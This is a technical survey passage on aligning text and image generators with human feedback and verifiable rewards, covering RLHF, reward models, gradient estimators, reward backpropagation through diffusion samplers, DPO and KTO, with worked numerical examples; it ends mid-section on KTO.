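# Aligning Generative Models with Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards When the Reward Cannot Be Differentiated

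## Generative models, rewards and the standard RLHF method

A generative model is a neural network that produces new data, such as text or images, usually in response to a written prompt. Developers first train it to imitate a very large collection of existing examples, then train it on a measure of how good its outputs are. The measure may be a person's preference between two answers, a score from a second network trained to predict such preferences, or the result from a program that runs code the model wrote. This second phase is called post-training, and its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT.

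Many of these measures cannot be differentiated, which is a problem because neural networks learn from gradients. These are derivatives that show how a small change to each of the network's parameters, its internal numbers, would change some quantity. A person comparing two finished answers gives only a preference, and a program checking a finished output gives only test results. Neither supplies a derivative. Many of the techniques in this field are ways to use such feedback to update the parameters.

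### How the models generate

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take as the starting point of their survey:

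p(s) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) · …

The bar means "given". If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the three together have probability 0.09. Training adjusts the parameters to make the text in the collection as probable as possible. Because the network outputs every factor in the product, we can run it to compute the exact probability of any answer. For a fixed prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over outputs y, written π(y | x). Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system improves by acting and receiving rewards, call such a distribution a policy. The term also applies to image generators.

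Most image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. To train a diffusion model, developers take real images and mix in more and more noise until nothing of the picture remains. For each level of noise, the network learns the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. Diffusion researchers call this direction the score function, which is unrelated to a reward's score. To generate an image, the model runs the noising process backwards from pure noise, usually adding a little randomness at each step. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers, which the network receives along with the noisy image (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*).

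Flow models are close relatives. As *Value Flows* (2025) explains, they follow a deterministic path, so the starting noise alone settles the result. Their training is easy to write down. *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion* (2026) gives the common version, which draws a straight line from a noise sample x₀ to a real image x₁:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, with velocity x₁ − x₀

The network sees the mixture xₜ and the time t, and learns to output the velocity. Take a single pixel with noise value 0.8 and true value 0.2. Halfway along, its value is 0.5 and the velocity is −0.6. A noisy image is compatible with many clean ones, however, so the network can only learn an average. In the description of *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), the velocity points towards the average of all the clean images that fit the current noisy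 one. That average shifts as the noise clears, so the generated paths bend even though the training lines are straight, and the sampler moves in short steps:

x_next = xₜ + Δt · v(xₜ, t, prompt)

Language models compute the probability of a text as they generate it, but neither kind of image model does this for the finished image. Several methods for text are therefore hard to apply to images.

### Why imitation is not enough

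A model trained only to imitate text will continue a prompt, which is different from answering a question. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a line about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences. The base model's output was consistent with its training, since web pages do run on like that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the problem as a mismatch of objectives, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

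Giving a model better examples to imitate helps, but only partly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons. The training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice between synonyms. It also pushes the model to put probability on every human example, including the poor ones. And when the model generates text by itself, it builds on its own earlier tokens instead of a human's, so quality can fall as the text moves away from what it was trained on. Image models have at least the second problem, because the standard loss trains them to reproduce ugly training pictures along with good ones.

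Liu and colleagues point out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. For some tasks, nobody can supply an example. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot.

### RLHF step by step

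Ouyang and colleagues gave RLHF its standard form with InstructGPT, a family of models trained from OpenAI's GPT-3. The first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is still imitation. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 such prompts. They made 16 passes through the data. The model's error on held-out examples stopped improving after the first pass, but further passes still raised the ratings that people gave its answers, so even at this step imitation error did not fully track quality.

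The second step collects comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so a labeller who reads nine answers provides 36 comparisons. A judgement that one of two outputs for the same prompt is better is called a paired annotation. Scores on an absolute scale had proved less reliable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noted in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained numbers. Comparisons are noisy too, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

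In the third step a reward model learns to predict the choices. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and had the network output a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, connects these numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

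Suppose answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a labeller will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of chosen answers and lowering those of rejected ones, most strongly where the prediction was most wrong. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

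The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, so 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the human-written answers averaged zero. Labellers also compared only answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher score than a good answer to another. The formula also simplifies human choices by treating them as nearly certain when the gap is wide, whereas people make mistakes at any gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers.

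The last step optimises the policy, and it needs prompts but no further labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, the reference model π_ref, serves as an anchor. The objective is to maximise

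E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model would rarely give. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In practice, the software subtracts the penalty from each answer's reward. For example, an answer that the policy now gives four times as often as the reference model loses β · log 4, or about 1.39β.

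According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to define part of the task. They asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

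This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs, and makes the probabilities add up to one. No policy does better than π_opt, because the objective for one prompt equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt.

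So the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. For example, suppose the reference model gives one answer to a prompt 90% probability and the only other answer 10%, and their rewards are 0 and 1. The best policy gives the second answer 23% probability when β = 1, 45% when β = 0.5 and 99.96% when β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues state the same objective and solution for images.

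Training is still necessary even when the formula is known, because nobody can compute Z(x) for realistic outputs. Ziegler and colleagues generated passages of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10¹¹² passages. They estimated the optimum by drawing many samples from the reference model and reweighting them, but this was computationally feasible only for policies that stay close to the reference model. Their trained policy was still well short of this estimate after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

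### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings since at least 2008. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, taking three to five seconds per pair. A reward network learned from these comparisons while the agent trained to maximize the reward it predicted. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

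Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method, with a KL penalty, to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make its prose more cheerful or more descriptive. Summarization worked less well. After 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet labellers preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84% of the time. The team suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tried summarization again with bigger models and much closer contact with the labellers. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts to the original human ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size.

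In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to instructions in general. Labellers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Most of the test prompts came from people already using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that people had written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the training fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values at large. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained with nearly the same method.

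### Where RLHF sits now

RLHF dominated discussion of post-training in early 2023, but it is now one stage among several. Lambert's *RLHF Book* divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. Preference tuning includes RLHF and relatives such as direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a developer can replace the reward model with a checking program without changing the optimisation step. *LoongSage* (2026) traces a further shift towards tasks in which the model takes many steps and uses outside tools.

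Developers often do without human preference data when a program can check the model's output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that projects on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning entirely, and argues that it works well for shaping taste but poorly for correctness. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of the language model Mellum 2 used RLVR as the last training stage because every prompt in their data allowed an unambiguous check. They therefore did not need a reward model, whose noise might have obscured the signal.

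Open-ended writing has no such check, so RLHF is still used for it, often near the end of training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that begins with supervised fine-tuning, continues through reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent work, and ends with RLHF. The rewards that are hardest to game come first, so that the model spends less time training against the ones it might exploit. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended answers, from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on its creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. GLM-4.5-Air, another post-trained model built on the same base, scored 60.3% on the creative writing prompts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing process, in which teams keep updating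 the preference data and the reward models.

### Four questions to ask of any method

Methods that extend or replace parts of this recipe have quite different requirements, and these often determine which method a developer can use.

| Question | What a "yes" commits the developer to |
|---|---|
| Does it need a reward gradient? | A reward with a usable derivative with respect to the output. A person's click or a test program has none. |
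| Does it need paired annotations? | Judgements between two outputs for the same prompt. Separate likes, dislikes or scores will not do as they stand. |
| Does it need fresh samples? | Generating new outputs throughout training, and having something at hand to judge them. A fixed collection is not enough. |
| Does it need the likelihood of an output? | Computing or approximating how probable the policy makes a given output. This is simple for text and difficult for most image models. |

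## Training with and without the gradient of the reward

Some methods use the reward's gradient, which measures, for example, how much the score would rise if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Others use only the reward's value, a single number for each finished output. These methods work "without a differentiable reward" and treat the reward as a black box. Their training updates would be the same if the reward function were replaced with a list of outputs and their scores. The reward may still have a derivative, but these methods ignore it.

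The policy must be differentiable in either case, because all the methods below compute how a change in its parameters θ affects its outputs or their probabilities.

### Two formulas for the same gradient

Both approaches train the policy to increase J(θ), the average reward of its outputs for a prompt x, but they use different expressions for that average.

Reward backpropagation treats an output as a function of the parameters and some random noise ε, so that y = g(θ, ε). In an image generator, ε is the starting noise and g is the whole sampling procedure. The noise has the same distribution whatever θ is, so we can differentiate inside the average, and the chain rule gives

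∇J = E[ ∂r/∂y · ∂g/∂θ ]

The factor ∂r/∂y is the reward gradient, and ∂g/∂θ describes how the output changes with the parameters. The software computes their product by working backwards from the score through the reward model and then the generator, which requires both derivatives to exist.

The likelihood-ratio estimator starts from a sum over all possible outputs:

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

This is where the reward's derivative drops out. A change in θ alters how often the policy produces a particular output, but that output's score stays the same. Each r(x, y) is therefore a constant, and only the probabilities need differentiating:

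∇J = Σ r(x, y) · ∇π(y | x)

The sum has far too many terms to compute, so the last step turns it back into an average that sampling can estimate. The derivative of log π is ∇π / π, which means that ∇π equals π · ∇log π. Substituting this gives

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

To use the formula, a developer samples outputs, scores them, and computes the parameter change that would make each one more probable. The update is the average of these changes, weighted by reward. Ronald Williams published the method as REINFORCE in 1992, and PPO builds on it. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a reward that a neural network helps to compute. The reward is still only a scalar weight on each sample, and no gradient flows through that network.

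### An example with two outputs

Suppose a policy can give only two outputs, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The probability of the good one is a sigmoid of a single parameter, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), and is currently 0.2. The average reward is p, and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the exact gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The likelihood-ratio estimator estimates this number from samples. The derivative of log p is 1 − p = 0.8, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p = −0.2. Multiplying each derivative by the reward for its output gives an estimate of 0.8 when the policy draws the good output and 0 when it draws the bad one. The average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.16, as it should be.

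However, no single sample gives 0.16, and the standard deviation of the estimates is 0.32, twice the true gradient. Averaging n samples divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, so it takes 400 samples to reduce it to a tenth of the true gradient. With only ten samples, there is an 11% chance that none of the outputs is good, in which case the estimate is zero.

Subtracting a number b, called a baseline, from every reward reduces this noise. As long as b does not depend on the output it is applied to, the average gradient estimate stays the same, because the derivatives of the log-probabilities average to zero: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0. A common choice for b is the average reward, which is 0.2 here.

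| | Probability | Derivative of log-probability | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with baseline 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good output | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Bad output | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

With the baseline, bad outputs also contribute. Their reward is below average, so the update makes them less probable, which in this example means raising p. The number of samples needed falls from 400 to 225. Setting b = 0.8 works even better than using the average reward, because both outputs then give exactly 0.16 and the noise disappears, though this is a peculiarity of having only two outputs.

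Baselines matter more when the rewards have an arbitrary zero point, as reward model scores do. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the correct gradient at 0.16 but changes the two estimates to 80.8 and −20, with a standard deviation of about 40.

Reward backpropagation fails on this example. To draw an output, the software picks a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the good output if the number is below p. A tiny change in θ almost never changes the output, so the derivative is zero for practically every draw. Averaging these derivatives gives zero, which is the wrong gradient. Language models have the same problem whenever they draw a token.

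### Which rewards have a usable gradient?

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is differentiable, but sampling the text it scores is not. The reward model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and its score is a differentiable function of those numbers. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) identifies the preceding step, where the generator samples a discrete token, as the one that blocks the gradient. The gradient can pass from the score back to the embeddings but not to the generator's probabilities, so RLHF with PPO treats a differentiable reward model as a black box.

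Several groups have found ways to use the reward's gradient even though choosing discrete tokens blocks it. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) trains a language model that produces speech as a sequence of tokens. The reward measures how well a second network can recover the written text from those tokens. The paper replaces the hard choice of a token with Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the token scores and then takes a weighted mixture of tokens. The mixture changes smoothly with the token scores, so the gradient can pass through it, and training needs neither PPO nor direct preference optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) moves a continuous representation of the whole response along the reward gradient and converts it to tokens only at the end.

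A reward model trained on real tokens may score a mixture of them unreliably. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance* says earlier methods give up either the reliability of the reward or the accuracy of the gradient, and proposes blending inputs in proportions that vary from token to token.

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used a differentiable substitute for JPEG file size, which is a whole number of bytes from standard software and so seems to have no gradient. They rewrote JPEG compression and decompression in a differentiable form, fixed the compression ratio, and rewarded images that changed little when compressed and restored. This reward measures reconstruction error, which is related to file size but isn't the same thing. The trained model produced simple subjects on plain backgrounds. With the sign of the reward reversed,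 it produced dense texture and, after too much training, an octopus with more than eight arms.

A person's click has no gradient, but a developer can train a network to predict clicks and differentiate the network instead. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) includes such surrogates among the differentiable methods. The resulting gradient is only as good as the network's prediction. A unit test has no obvious surrogate of this kind, because the program it tests is discrete text, and most small edits leave the result unchanged while a few flip it between pass and fail.

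### Backpropagating through an image generator

Reward backpropagation suits images better than text because pixels are continuous and each denoising step is differentiable. The number of steps makes it difficult, since a sampler may run the network 50 times for one image, and backpropagating through each run requires the intermediate values from its forward pass.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, calculated the memory required for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model. Ordinary training on one image at a time takes about 20 GB of graphics memory, so backpropagating through all 50 steps would take about 1 TB. Their method, AlignProp, reduces this with two standard techniques. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, with 800,000 parameters instead of 800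 million, which halves the memory to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest when needed, which brings the total down to 15 GB but roughly doubles the computation per training step.

Long chains also make the gradient unstable. Backpropagation multiplies together the Jacobians of all the steps, each of which is the matrix of derivatives of a step's output with respect to its input. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) explains that this product can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of steps. For instance, if every step magnified the gradient by a factor of 1.2, 50 steps would magnify it about 9,000 times.

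*ImageReward* (2023) introduced a reward model trained on 137,000 expert comparisons, along with ReFL, a training method that avoids backpropagating through the long chain of sampling steps. ReFL stops the sampler at a random point late in the process, uses the network to predict the clean image in one step, scores that prediction and backpropagates through that step alone.

DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, finishes the image before scoring it. They first backpropagated through all 50 denoising steps, then through only the last K. This truncation gave better results, even though it should make the gradient less accurate. On HPSv2, a reward model that predicts which images people prefer, Stable Diffusion scored 0.270 before training. After 10,000 training steps, it scored 0.303 with the full chain, 0.343 with K = 10 and 0.347 with K = 1. Their best variant, DRaFT-LV, reached 0.354.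 It repeatedly adds fresh noise to the finished image and denoises it in one step, then combines the gradients from these repeats to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate.

Clark and colleagues attribute the poor result of training through the full chain to exploding gradients, and limiting the gradient's size closed part of the gap. Beyond about 30 steps, the truncated and full gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the truncated gradient is not just a cleaner version of the full one. Training on the last step alone still changed the whole process, because the model uses the same weights at every step. The new weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps before the images changed much.

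Prabhudesai and colleagues objected to backpropagating through only a small, fixed number K of final denoising steps. Early steps mostly determine what a picture contains and late ones its fine detail, so a small, fixed K might leave the content unchanged. But when they backpropagated through every step, their model produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They therefore drew K at random between 0 and 50 for each update.

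### Does ignoring the gradient waste information?

In 2023, methods that use the gradient of the reward looked far more efficient than those that don't. Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT, which uses the gradient, with DDPO, which applies the likelihood-ratio estimator to image models by treating each denoising step as a decision. The reward was an aesthetic score from 1 to 10, and the prompts were the names of 45 common animals. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4.

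They argued that many rewards are differentiable or can be made so, and that in those cases reinforcement learning "discards useful information". For an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, a black-box method receives one number, while the reward gradient contains 786,432, one for each colour value. Each of these indicates which way to change its colour value.

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reply, which is that the gradient developers can practically compute is usually not the one they want. Many methods, with and without the reward gradient, estimate the same quantity, which is the direction to push a half-denoised image so that the finished image will score higher. Backpropagating through the entire denoising chain would give the correct direction but is impractical. Methods that need less computation guess the clean image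 and differentiate the reward there. When the image is still mostly noise, this guess is an average of many possible pictures. A blur between two good pictures may itself score badly, and the gradient is then precise but wrong. Truncated DRaFT avoids the bad guess by giving the early steps no guidance. The likelihood-ratio estimator, which uses scores of finished images, is correct on average at every step but noisy, especially near the end of denoising.

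This also helps to explain the 2023 result. An aesthetic score depends heavily on detail added late in generation, where reward gradients work well. When Lee and colleagues tested existing gradient methods on prompts where content also mattered, performance dropped sharply. They improved those methods by taking the gradient at the finished image and giving more weight to the early steps. They also redesigned a black-box method, which reached 0.97 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, with about a fifth as much training as before. The gradient still helped in a small artificial problem, where estimates that used it usually improved faster with extra samples than estimates that looked equally far ahead without it.

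Besides slowing training, noise can change a model in unintended ways. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* reports that images from Flow-GRPO, a later likelihood-ratio method for flow models, drifted in style. It attributes this to noisy updates, which make many random changes to the model before the reward reaches a given level.

In newer comparisons, training with the gradient still takes less compute. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on a version of HPSv2 with two gradient methods and with DanceGRPO, another likelihood-ratio method. Trained annotators then rated images for 500 prompts.

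| Training | GPU hours | Reward score | Images rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 16 | 0.298 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 24 | 0.296 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 480 | 0.297 | 3.7% |

The gradient methods reached about the same score with a twentieth to a thirtieth of the computation. But the annotators liked none of the three results better than the original model's images, despite the higher scores. Shen and colleagues did much better by changing the reward. Their method, which also uses reward gradients, scores an image against a description with a wanted quality, such as realism, then subtracts its score against a description with an unwanted quality. Biases that affect both scores largely cancel. The reward score in the table stayed at 0.289, while the share of images rated excellent rose to 29.4%.

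Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, found that the better method depended on the reward and the base model. On FLUX.1-dev, ReFL raised HPSv3, a newer preference score, from 9.89 to 12.00, and Flow-GRPO raised it to 12.06. A separate measure of image quality fell from 72.9 to 56.8 with ReFL but rose to 75.9 with Flow-GRPO. On a different base model, with ImageReward as the target, ReFL beat Flow-GRPO on both the target and the quality measure.

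According to Passaro and colleagues, recent black-box methods that avoid step-by-step probabilities train up to about 50 times faster than those that use them, with similar rewards and image quality. So part of DRaFT's 200-fold lead probably came from the inefficiency of early likelihood-ratio methods for images, although nobody has rerun the 2023 test with the new methods. *LeapAlign* (2026), a newer gradient method, scores the real final image but backpropagates through a two-step shortcut that can start anywhere in the generation process, which makes it practical to train the early steps. It reports better results than likelihood-ratio methods on FLUX for both preference scores and GenEval.

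For a learned image reward, then, the gradient is still worth trying, mainly because it saves computation.

### Gradients from unfinished images

Much of the trouble with reward gradients comes from reward models that can score only finished images. Most current image generators work on latents, compressed representations that a decoder turns into pixels at the end. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) points out that with a pixel reward model, gradients must also pass back through the decoder, which adds computation. It proposes a reward model built on a diffusion network, which can score latents directly. This model learns from human preferences between images with noise added, and assumes that a comparison is less certain when there is more noise. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) joins the first part of a diffusion network to the last part of an existing reward model,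 with a small trained layer between them. The combined model predicts the reward from noisy latents and needs only light further training.

Feng and colleagues get the prediction from the image generator itself. They add 32 trainable tokens, called registers, that collect information from the generator's internal states without altering them. The registers are trained to rank pairs of noisy latents in the same order that an ordinary reward model ranks the finished images. Differentiating the registers' score gives a direction of improvement at each denoising step. The training target for each step is the frozen original model's move plus a small shift in that direction, so training doesn't require backpropagating through the denoising chain.

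On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this raised HPSv3 from 8.55 to 11.57 and slightly improved image quality. AlignProp reached 11.20 and Flow-GRPO reached 10.26. Across the two base models tested, it matched Flow-GRPO's score with 14 to 33 times fewer GPU hours. Because the registers learn from rankings alone, the same method could in principle supply a gradient for a black-box reward.

The registers' errors would affect that gradient. On latents that were 80% noise, the registers matched human preferences 68% of the time on average across four test sets, compared with 50% for guessing. HPSv3 matched them 75% of the time when it scored the finished images.

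## Learning from pairs and from single judgements

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) train the generator directly on human judgements, without a separate reward model. DPO uses comparisons between pairs of outputs, and KTO uses judgements of individual outputs as good or bad. In their basic forms, both methods are offline, meaning that they train on a fixed collection of outputs and the generator produces no new ones during training.

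### What each kind of label contains

| Feedback | What it tells the learner | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired annotation | Which of two outputs for a prompt is better | Whether either is good, and how far apart they are | Two outputs, and a person who reads both |
| Ranking | The order of several outputs for a prompt | The size of the gaps | More reading, but many pairs from each ranking |
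| Single-output label | Whether one output is acceptable | Which of two acceptable outputs is better | One click, often during ordinary use |
| Score | The order and the gaps | Whether two people use the scale in the same way | Hard for people to give consistently, cheap from a model |

Single-output labels are the easiest to get. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2024) points out that the internet is full of likes and dislikes, whereas somebody has to produce comparisons deliberately. A comparison, however, controls for the prompt. If the prompt is hard, both outputs suffer, but an annotator can still choose the better one. A dislike may be due to a poor output, a hard prompt or a strict user.

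### Why DPO needs pairs

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. The derivation, which Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) set out in *FestDPO*, starts from the best policy for the RLHF objective, π_opt = π_ref · exp(r / β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

So the best policy's probabilities reveal the reward, apart from the last term, which nobody can compute. However, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the output, so when A and B answer the same prompt it appears in both rewards and cancels:

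r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β · [ log(π_opt(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − log(π_opt(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)) ]

If A and B answered different prompts, the unknown quantity β · (log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂)) would remain. With a single output, β · log Z(x) would remain. DPO can therefore do without the reward model only if it trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt.

The last step replaces π_opt with the policy in training. Write h(y) for the log-ratio log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is positive when the policy makes an output more probable than the reference model does. The loss for one pair is then

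DPO loss = −log σ(β · (h(preferred) − h(rejected)))

where σ is the sigmoid function. This is the loss for training a reward model, with β · h in place of the reward model's score. For a language model, both log-ratios are easy to compute, and training looks much like ordinary supervised learning.

### When the preferred output becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the preferred output has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −1, the gap is 3. If the log-ratios are −1 and −4, the gap is still 3 and the loss is the same, but the policy is only 37% as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred output.

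An update that makes the rejected output less likely can also lower the probability of the preferred output, even though the gradient of the loss points towards raising it. This can happen because both outputs depend on the same parameters and often share much of their wording. The lost probability moves to other outputs, possibly ones that nobody has judged.

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, argue that training of this kind can make a model unlearn correct syntax and reasoning, because rejected answers are often fluent and partly right. Their loss adds a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, and a penalty that grows when the rejected answer's tokens become very improbable. It also stops widening the gap between the two answers at a set margin. They report better results than DPO on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, for models with three to four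 billion parameters. However, the term for preferred answers is ordinary imitation, so it also teaches the model any faults in those answers.

The gap has no limit, so if annotators always choose A over B, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and β no longer keeps the policy near the reference model. Afanasyev and Iov describe an earlier variant, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which regularises the gap to prevent this.

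### DPO for image generators

Diffusion models don't provide the probability of a finished image, so DPO needs a substitute for the log-ratio. Diffusion-DPO, also from 2023, uses denoising error, as Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*. The method adds random noise to the preferred image, and both the policy and the frozen reference model predict that noise. The reference model's squared error minus the policy's stands in for h(preferred). The method does the same for the rejected image and puts both numbers into the DPO loss.

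This works because a diffusion model's denoising errors, averaged over all noise levels, give a bound on the log-probability of an image. Each training step samples one noise level, so the estimate is noisy, but training doesn't require running the sampler or backpropagating through it. The problem of falling likelihood also occurs here, because the loss can improve while the policy denoises both images worse than before, as long as it gets worse by more on the rejected one.

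Some newer generators produce an image in one or a few steps and often have no denoising process to measure. For these, *FestDPO* estimates probabilities by generating 12 images each from the policy and the reference model, then measuring how close they lie to the preferred and rejected images in the feature space of a pretrained encoder. Training therefore requires fresh samples, though the labels stay fixed. Results barely changed with 8 or 24 images, even though 12 is a small number for estimating a density. People rated the trained version of the generator SDXL-Turbo at 4.20 for matching the prompt and 3.86 for aesthetics, compared with 3.68 and 3.15 for the original.

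### How KTO uses a single label

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) first ran a version of PPO on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every preferred output and −1 for every rejected one. Surprisingly, it matched DPO on all their models except the largest. This suggested that good-or-bad labels might be enough.

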